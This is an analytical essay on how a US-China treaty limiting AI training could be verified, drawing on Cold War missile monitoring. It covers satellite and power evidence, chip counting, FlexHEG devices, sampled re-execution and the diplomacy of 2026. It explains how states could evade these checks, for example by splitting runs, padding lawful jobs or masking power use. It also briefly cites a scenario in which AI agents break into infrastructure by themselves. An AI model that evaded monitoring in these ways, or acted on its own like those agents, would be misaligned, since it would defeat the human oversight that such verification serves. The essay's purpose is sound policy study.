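Satellites are much better at following a known site than at finding an unknown one, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out. Its best example is a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image taken less than three weeks earlier showed that crews had not finished the foundations. But the company had made the location public. A government trying to hide a data center would not, and it might choose a design that conceals the cooling equipment. Amazon's standard buildings already have no obvious fans outside, though Epoch AI expects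 cooling to become harder to hide as chips run hotter.

Much of the other evidence comes from American openness. Local governments in the United States post building and air-quality permits online, and these often give the number and size of a site's generators. Analysts also use thermal images and video from drones to tell whether a site is operating. An American analyst studying a secret site in China would have few of these sources. A drone there would need permission, just as Eisenhower's aircraft did.

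### Electricity

Power supply is another sign of AI development that outsiders could look for. A large site needs substations, and often its own gas turbines, which stand outdoors in most countries. In Memphis, Tennessee, the AI company xAI had permits for 15 turbines. In April 2025 photographs from a hired aircraft showed 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. The city's utility also published how many megawatts it was supplying, so outsiders could check the photographs against those figures.

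Power capacity gives only a rough estimate of compute, however. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts that site's computing equipment at 237 MW, with computing power equivalent to 199,000 H100s, or about 840 per megawatt. Horinger's Huawei chips provide the equivalent of about 480 H100s per megawatt. An analyst who knew only the power supply and guessed wrongly about the chips could misjudge a site's compute by a factor of about 1.75.

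### How large a training run is

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100, but in practice works at 40 per cent of that. The number of chips needed is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 161,000

An H100 draws about 0.7 kW, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that. At 1.4 kW per chip, the run needs about 225 MW, as much as all of Horinger, so a site that could host it would be hard to hide.

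A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the size, needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. The hardware would fit in an ordinary small data centre or an existing city building. The Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may have no clear signature.

A government trying to cheat could also spread the larger run over a year, so that it needed only about 40,000 chips and 55 MW. Instead of slowing the run, it could divide the chips among 50 sites of 4.5 MW each, but the sites would then have to exchange data over long distances, which makes training harder.

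The opposite case is probably more worrying. If Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, then Colossus 2 has the equivalent of nearly 1.2 million H100s. On the same assumptions, it could complete the larger run in under two weeks. A data centre takes as long to build as a silo did, but once one has been built for a lawful purpose, its owner could carry out a forbidden run before a rival had decided what the evidence showed.

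### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, matching a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

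| Years from now | Compute for the same capability (FLOP) | Chips for a 90-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 161,000 | 225 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 54,000 | 75 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18,000 | 25 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6,000 | 8 MW |
| 4 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2,000 | 3 MW |

After about three and a half years, a training run that once needed a site the size of Horinger would fit in the small data centre. Algorithmic progress at this rate would triple the effective capacity of a data centre each year, much as three-warhead missiles tripled the number of warheads a Minuteman silo could hold.

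The threefold figure is an average of uneven past progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Chips are improving too. Epoch AI finds that the record for compute at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, so each unit of compute needs about 30 per cent less electricity every year.

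The largest data centres still matter, because their owners benefit from the same improvements and can train even better models. A limit on large sites could therefore slow the leading developers for years, but it would be much less useful for preventing anyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability.

### Counting chips

If the buildings are too easy to disguise, a treaty could count the chips that go into them. Advanced AI chips are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, so 161,000 would cost about $5 billion. Few buyers could place that order secretly. The 3,200 chips for the smaller run would cost about $100 million, which many companies could spend without attracting notice.

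A chip is more like a warhead than a silo, though, since it is small and can go anywhere. Sales records show roughly how many chips exist, but not where they are. Epoch AI compares those records with the sites it tracks, and in November 2026 it estimated that the sites held 45 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the rest is presumably in lawful data centres that are too small or obscure for its list. Still, American analysts had slightly better coverage than this in September 1961 and could not firmly identify the one working Soviet missile complex.

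Outsiders have to estimate the output of China's chip factories. Epoch AI works from the supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, and calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping American export controls, estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029. Estimates based on factory output led the CIA to expect 140 to 200 Soviet missiles in mid-1961. The evidence about Huawei is much better, but smuggling or a change in export policy could make the forecast wrong.

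### What the building does not show

If a satellite image shows that a data centre's fans are spinning, its chips are evidently busy, but they may be training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI notes that the same sites may do both. It is often unclear even which company is using the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's Omaha site, for example, but marks this as "speculative", even though the site is in the United States.

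It is harder still to tell whether the work is civilian or military. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that two properties of a technology determine how difficult it is to control. One is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. If the two look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to catch cheating. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wider use worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used fall into a "dead zone". They studied 24 military technologies and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in this zone.

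Vaynman and Volpe's main example of a technology outside the dead zone is the ICBM. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the end of the decade missiles stood in silos while space rockets still took off from large, well-known pads, so the two were easy to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe think this change did more than better satellites to clear the way for SALT, after the proposed missile freeze of 1964 had failed. They probably overstate the earlier confusion, since the shared facilities were mostly at test ranges and American analysts had already listed 18 ICBM complexes elsewhere by 1963. But they are right that a limit is easier to check when the limited item looks different from other things.

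The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on a ban on anti-satellite weapons, and failed. In the 1970s spacecraft had become able to dock with a satellite to repair it, and they could as easily have disabled it. American officials thought they could not tell a weapon from a repair craft without inspections, but they were unwilling to show Soviet inspectors their own satellites.

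Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone, with "insurmountable challenges" for anyone trying to control it. Any sign of a system's purpose would be deep in its code, and states would not reveal the code because so much else depends on it. They suggest regulating how states behave with AI instead of what they possess, but admit that states could then respond only after the damage was done.

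This is a serious argument, but it is an extrapolation, because they left out of their data components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely make weapons work better, and AI is at least partly one of these. Their argument is also about separating military AI from civilian AI. A treaty that limited every training run above a certain size would not need that distinction, just as the INF Treaty banned nuclear and conventional missiles alike. It would restrict much valuable civilian work, though, and the problem of integration would remain, because the inspected data centres would be full of commercial secrets.

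The finished model is the hardest part of AI development to observe from outside. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An observer could not tell whether anyone had copied it, or how many copies there were. SALT's negotiators had given up on counting spare missiles in storage, even though each missile weighed many tonnes.

### Does AI have a missile gap?

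Outsiders can at least estimate how far China is behind the United States by testing the models that developers in both countries release. They give the models the same problems and measure how long after an American model a Chinese one reaches the same score. Scher and colleagues, citing figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis, wrote in 2025 that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might take about six months to catch up.

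That is surprising given Horinger's 7 per cent. If compute were as closely tied to capability as silos were to missiles, a country with so much less compute should be further behind. Part of the explanation is that followers need less of it. At a threefold improvement in efficiency each year, a developer who matches a model six months later needs about 58 per cent of the compute. Developers also don't need to use a whole data centre for one training run, and Chinese firms may use chips that are outside China or that nobody has counted. Outsiders who judged Chinese models by the size of Chinese data centres would therefore probably have underestimated them.

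The tests have a weakness of their own, which is that they cover only what developers choose to release. A company may keep a better model for months while it checks for safety problems, or use it privately to build the next one. A military programme might never release anything. The real gap between the leading models is:

gap between releases + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose Chinese releases trail comparable American ones by six months. If American developers typically hold a finished model for four months and Chinese developers for one, the real gap is nine months. If the delays are the other way round, it is three. If Chinese developers held theirs for eight months and American developers for one, China would be a month ahead, although the tests would show it six months behind.

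In 1960 the Air Force and its opponents argued over missiles that nobody had photographed. Today's AI analysts are better off, since anyone can try a released model. But a government worried about falling behind cares most about unreleased models, and for those it depends on spies, leaks and what the companies say about themselves. As in 1960, this leaves room for worst-case guessing and for arguments from parties with a stake in the estimates.

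### The thresholds in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft is the fullest attempt to turn this into treaty language. Scher and colleagues believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and they want to halt its development, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could veto decisions by its technical body. The draft's main limits are on training compute. The last two columns of the table below use the same assumptions as the earlier calculation.

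| Training run | Rule in the draft | Chips needed at the limit, over 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | 3 | 5 kW |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 320 | 450 kW |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than 320 | More than 450 kW |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model that already exists | Banned | More than 32 | More than 45 kW |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues justify the low limits by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need and that the amount keeps falling. For the same reason, they would also ban some research into better training methods, though satellites could not verify that ban.

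No satellite would notice 320 chips either, so the draft relies on knowing where the chips are. Owners would have to report their chips and keep any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Governments would check these reports against sales records, power use and their own intelligence, and would track new chips from the factory. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so small unmonitored clusters are a tolerable risk at first. But the same chips would pass the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which approval is required, in 18 days, and their owner could easily go ahead without asking for it.

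Scher and colleagues kept SALT's phrase "national technical means" and defined it to include thermal imaging, signals interception and cyber operations as well as satellites. The United States and China would each want to check the other independently, so a ban on interfering with these means matters, as it did in 1972, because it makes blinding a satellite a breach in itself. The ban may matter more for AI than it did for missiles, because an entire training run could take place during a few weeks without data, while a silo takes longer to dig.

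Including cyber operations makes the rule harder to apply. A satellite takes its pictures from outside, but a cyber operation usually means breaking into someone's network. If the treaty protected that as a means of verification, a company that repaired a security flaw might be interfering with verification. Presumably neither government would accept that, so the negotiators would have to specify which kinds of spying the treaty protected.

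By 2025 Baker had moved away from relying on chips alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones, which is the lesson of the nuclear plants that inspectors missed. It covers the use of finished models as well as training. Its six main methods of verification depend on the chips, on devices attached to them, or on people, including whistleblowers and spies, with satellite images only as a supplement.

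## Access inside data centres, and whether rivals would grant it

A satellite can show that a data centre's chips are busy, but a rival government would need access to the building, the machines or the staff to learn what the chips are computing. How much access it needs depends on the rule it is checking. Daley examines an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of training runs.

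National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and other owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without leaving a trace. A secretariat run jointly by both governments would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for a visit when it found a discrepancy. During the Cold War, by contrast, each government analysed its own evidence and drew its own conclusions.

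The secretariat would have to establish that each declared run happened as described, that the known data centres had no spare computing time for an undeclared one, and that nobody had a hidden data centre. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way in a working paper based on published research and 18 interviews with experts.

The table lists the main methods. The last column reflects what researchers thought in 2024 and 2025.

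| Method | Cold War relative | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting sites and counting chips | INF baseline inspections | Size and layout of the site | Could begin at once, given access |
| Location signals from chips | None close | Rough location | Needs chips that resist tampering better |
| Sealed records made by the chips | Missile telemetry | Code, data and weights, if the seal fails | Basic features on sale, but not secure against a state |
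| Devices on the links between chips | CargoScan | Code, data and weights, if the device leaks | Proposed |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Weighing railcars at Votkinsk | Patterns of use | Simple sensors exist, but the analysis is unsolved |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Bombers without bomb-bay doors | Layout, but no code | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Repeating a sample of the work | Opening eight canisters a year | Code, data and weights | Needs a computing centre both sides trust |
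| Interviews and whistleblowers | Defectors and spies | Anything the staff know | Could begin soon |

### Counting the chips

In the simplest check, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit each declared site, count the AI chips and install cameras so that nobody can remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could start doing this immediately if they were willing to open their data centres.

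One proposal is to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at splitting training across several sites, which makes each site harder to find. But this works only for chips made after monitoring begins. Chips already sold would be as hard to account for as the missiles that had left the Soviet plant at Votkinsk before American inspectors arrived.

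A chip could also report its own position. Several servers around the world would each send it a question and time the answer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,000 km away:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The owner can delay an answer but cannot make it arrive faster than the speed of light allows. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place. The method reveals less than an inspection does, but it depends on chips whose owners cannot extract the keys.

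### Accounting for chip time

Once inspectors know how many chips a site has, they know the most work it could have done. They can then subtract the work they have confirmed and see whether enough time remains for a hidden run. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips. In 90 days they could work for:

20,000 × 24 × 90 = 43.2 million chip-hours

If the inspectors can confirm 40 million of these chip-hours, 3.2 million remain unexplained. A chip working at 40 per cent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so the unexplained time would be enough for a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rule applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP, the site could not have broken it alone, but three such sites working together could have.

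A lower threshold requires far more exact accounts. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft treaty, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 per cent of this site's chip time. A developer could also hide an unlawful job by exaggerating how much computing a lawful one needed, so inspectors would need to know how efficiently each job should have run.

The most direct evidence would come from the chips themselves. Many already have security features to protect customers. One lets a chip start only with approved software. Another, confidential computing, protects data while the chip works on it, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. With similar features, a chip could keep a sealed record of what it ran. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any.

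But these features were designed to stop hackers. A government that wanted to cheat would own the data centre, have plenty of time to take the chips apart, and might have influence over the manufacturer. The United States would have to trust records made by Huawei's chips, and China would have to trust records made by Nvidia's. INF inspectors let their hosts buy and study one of their radiation detectors. An equivalent for chips would be to scan one and compare its circuits with the published design, but researchers have not yet worked out how to do this for a chip with billions of parts.

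### Devices outside the chip

Rivals that don't trust each other's chips could attach monitoring devices that both sides have examined. A network tap would copy the data that chips exchange, and a secure computer would check whether the traffic matched the declared job. Existing data centres could add some versions without replacing their chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware next to each chip.

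A more ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would put a secure processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and report only whether they matched. It could also destroy the chip if someone tampered with the enclosure. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed the design of suitable taps and enclosures among the open problems.

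Like CargoScan, the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, these devices would have to reveal enough to answer one question and nothing more. A network tap would sit next to a company's most valuable code, so governments should expect at least as much argument as CargoScan caused.

Some of these devices would also carry a danger that CargoScan did not, since American inspectors at Votkinsk could not use it to switch off the missile plant. The FlexHEG processor could control which other chips its chip may communicate with. This would help enforce a limit, but anyone who took control of such processors might be able to cripple a rival's computing in a crisis. Baker's group suggests requiring several parties to approve any such action, which would help only if the approval system itself were secure.

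Power meters would reveal less. They could show how hard the chips were working, but a cheat could try to disguise one kind of work as another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could catch a government determined to cheat. They think the chances improve if inspectors can look at the code for a while, because they could then learn what each kind of work looks like on the meter.

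### Machines that can run a model but not easily train one

SALT II did not count an aircraft as a bomber if it lacked something a bomber needed, such as bomb-bay doors. Some AI researchers want to change data centres in a similar way, so that they lack something restricted AI work would need.

During a large training run, groups of chips constantly send each other corrections to the model's weights. When the chips are used to answer questions, they send mostly text to the outside world. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors would need to see the cables and equipment but not the code.

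Suppose each group could send only 10 megabytes a second. A group producing 100,000 words or word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, would need 0.4 megabytes a second. But a full set of corrections for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight, would be a million megabytes and take about 28 hours to send. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

A group could still train a smaller model by itself. On the earlier assumptions, 128 chips would take about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than six years to reach 10²⁵. Developers are also learning to compress the corrections and send them less often, so a limit that works now might be too loose in a few years.

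Chips built only for inference would go further, because they could run a finished model but not adjust its weights. Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies to start developing early. Designing them would be difficult because training and inference use much of the same arithmetic. Some training also now consists largely of letting a model attempt problems and then rewarding its successes. The attempts are inference, so a developer could run them on permitted chips and use a small number of other chips to adjust the model. Companies would also still have the millions of general-purpose chips they already own.

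### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors could also check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would save a snapshot of the model every few minutes, along with the code and data used between snapshots. The inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun the training from the snapshot at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next snapshot.

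Suppose a 90-day run on 161,000 chips were divided into 10,000 intervals of about 13 minutes, and the developer had falsified 100 of them. If inspectors repeated 300 intervals, or 3 per cent of the run, their chance of catching at least one false interval would be about 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. This would occupy about 4,800 chips for 90 days. Repeating only 30 intervals would occupy about 480 chips, but the chance of catching the developer would fall to 26 per cent.

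They would also need to do it in a data centre that both they and the developer trust. The inspectors must be sure that its computers give correct results, and the developer must be sure that they do not leak the model. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". The same calculation can also give slightly different results on different machines, because they round numbers differently. The inspectors would therefore have to allow a tolerance, as the INF inspectors did with their 3 per cent, and a developer could try to hide cheating within it.

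### Asking the staff

Governments could get evidence from people who work on AI, through interviews or programmes that protect whistleblowers. Employees may know about hidden sites, false records and undeclared work, so their evidence is relevant to every part of the problem. Collecting it also requires little new technology.

Its value depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With ten people it would be about 10 per cent. But a government would choose loyal people and threaten the others, so their decisions would not be independent. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Moscow still managed to deny it until 1992.

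Whistleblowing would also favour the more closed country. An American engineer can speak to a journalist or a senator, while a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison or worse. China would therefore probably learn more from a whistleblowing programme than the United States would, just as the Soviet Union had learned more from American newspapers and congressional hearings than the United States had from Soviet public sources.

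Baker and colleagues think a finished version of any one of their six layers (chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) could check an agreement by itself. If three layers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. But chip records, taps and sensors all miss a site that inspectors don't know about, so combining them would do little to catch cheating there. They also accept that states could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have made a lot more progress.

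### When better analysis makes things worse

In the 1960s, better seismic analysis was almost entirely helpful, because it left fewer tremors to inspect. Daley argues that AI will be different because familiar verification problems make each other worse. Each additional check may expose something valuable, but restricting the check to protect secrets leaves some doubt about compliance. Better analysis reduces that doubt but also extracts more secrets from the same data, and domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand still more checks.

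For example, a company might agree to share power readings because, at the time, nobody can learn much from them except how busy its chips are. Two years later, a better AI system might use the stored readings to work out how large the company's models are or how it trains them, and the company could not take the readings back. Soviet officials at Votkinsk had a similar concern in 1990, when they questioned how the Americans would store the tapes from CargoScan.

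A device that reported only whether a rule had been kept would considerably weaken Daley's argument, because there would be little stored data to reanalyse. The FlexHEG researchers want to build such devices, but until they work, governments would have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because inspectors with more access can often make up for missing technology, but an agreement reached soon would therefore be the most intrusive kind. The trade-off between transparency and security is at its worst now and might ease with better equipment.

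Panda and his co-author James McKeon doubt that equipment will decide the matter. They write that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were domestic and international politics, although the available technology also limited what governments could do. Panda has also written with Christopher LaRoche about the problems with comparing AI to nuclear weapons, but he and McKeon think the comparison is useful for verification. They recommend doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

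The INF Treaty supports that advice. By 1987 the negotiators could draw on four years of work at Sandia on monitoring factory gates. But engineers had to build CargoScan after the treaty was signed, and they finished it late.

### Why would the leader agree?

The strongest objection to all these schemes is that a government may not want the race to stay even. If it expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it has no reason to give its rival warning or let anyone inspect its data centres, and better sensors would not give it one. Daley accepts this objection. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it, and he notes that a race with a permanent winner might offer no such basis for agreement.

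An example with invented numbers shows how little confidence a leader needs to refuse. Suppose a government values a lasting lead at 10, and a lasting lead for its rival at −10. If neither gets one, unmonitored competition costs it 1, because both sides keep having to respond to surprises in a hurry. Monitored competition is worth 0 and prevents anyone from getting a lasting lead. If *q* is the government's estimate of its own chance of a lasting lead, and *r* its estimate of the rival's chance, unmonitored competition is worth:

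10*q* − 10*r* − (1 − *q* − *r*)

If a government puts its own chance and its rival's at 20 per cent each, the value is −0.6 and it should accept monitoring. If it puts its own chance at 30 per cent and its rival's at 20 per cent, the value is 0.5 and it should refuse. The rival, if it agrees with these estimates, gets −1.5 and would strongly favour monitoring. When both governments think they are ahead, both refuse.

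Daley replies that limited warning can suit both sides when neither expects a small lead to last. A lead in AI may be hard to keep, since Chinese releases have trailed American ones by only about six months and finished models are easy to copy. But if AI systems soon do most of the work of improving AI, a six-month lead might grow. People who disagree about whether leads last will also disagree about whether rivals could ever accept checks, and evidence about verification cannot resolve that disagreement.

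The country that is behind may also refuse, because a ceiling on computing would favour whoever had already built the largest data centres, much as the missile freeze proposed in 1964 would have favoured the United States. China makes this complaint about nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) dismissed talks between China, Russia and the United States as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. A rule that only required warning of large runs would avoid some of this unfairness, because the country behind could keep building. It would also reveal more about the leader, which would have more runs to declare.

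Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would have to obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. This difference between the legal systems is real, and it is a good reason not to rely on domestic law or whistleblowers alone, but it doesn't show that China intends to cheat. The Soviet Union had no independent courts either, yet it destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while inspectors watched.

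The United States might also do without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that if export controls and good security kept advanced AI inside the country, the government could regulate it by ordinary law, at least for a while. That becomes less plausible the closer Chinese developers get to American ones.

### Waiting for a disaster

A serious accident could change what both governments want. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, expect that an AI system will one day cause many deaths, for instance by cutting off electricity to tens of millions of people, and that Trump and Xi will then negotiate directly. Their analysis, "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty", is based on interviews with negotiators. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that a treaty is a non-starter because it would need the Senate's approval.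 Harris said that the United States does not yet have the technology to confirm with confidence that China had stopped.

Senate approval matters less than he suggests. The Senate never approved SALT II, yet both countries kept to most of its limits until 1986. His point about timing is stronger. Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed on a test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis, but it left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Governments that start designing checks after an AI disaster may likewise be able to agree only on limits they already know how to check.

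### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China decided to set up a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. They held the first round in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments said they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence", where the Chinese one uses AI. The difference hardly matters for talks, but the two sides would have to settle it before writing a rule to avoid another loophole like the one created by leaving "heavy" missile undefined in SALT I.

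Neither the dialogue nor the channel involves verification or enforcement. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is an example. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, and President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that it had provided under a European agreement.

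A hotline for AI could be useful after an attack that nobody ordered. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites LaRoche's example of AI agents that break into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not behind the attack, since a guilty government would also use the hotline to deny it. Tamper-evident records of what the agents did would make the denial more believable, so some tools for checking a treaty might be worth having even without a treaty. The two governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident.

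On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that he warned against illusions about their differences. If the two countries later wanted to rely on each other's test results, they would need to know that the model tested was the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to run both the test and the deployed model in a locked environment. This could confirm that the models match without showing the weights to either side.

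Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says they agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing had objected.

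Bessent later told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. Monitoring would be very hard, because an inspector might confirm that a missile battery has a button for a human to press, but not that the person pressing it does more than follow the machine's advice.

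Trump said on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". If he meant the second remark, he is in the position of a front-runner with no reason to accept checks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report by the Taiwanese news outlet udn, gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

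### Who would do the checking?

Neither the United States nor China has an obvious institution to run an inspection system. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American process for testing advanced models as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. In China at least eight state bodies have an interest, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of advanced AI. In 1987 the generals and weapons designers who would host INF inspectors at least belonged to established organisations that knew what they had to protect.

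*AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, supports continued talks but says that negotiators must never agree to binding commitments or "verifiable metrics". It warns that finance officials looking for something to announce at a summit might accept technical rules they do not understand. A 2026 essay from the Carnegie Endowment is more hopeful, though it also says that binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. It proposes that each country make its own AI safer in parallel. This would require no inspectors, but each government would have to take the other's progress largely on trust.

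AI companies may provide the nearest thing to resident inspectors. The calls to "pace" AI development that Panda and McKeon discuss include a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside a company could see unreleased models and ask why a cluster was busy, which no satellite can do. The INF inspectors at Votkinsk could not enter the plant, but they worked for the rival government and had rights under a treaty, while the evaluators would depend on the company they were checking for access. Beijing would have little reason to trust their reports on American AI, and the arrangement would give Washington no information about Chinese AI.
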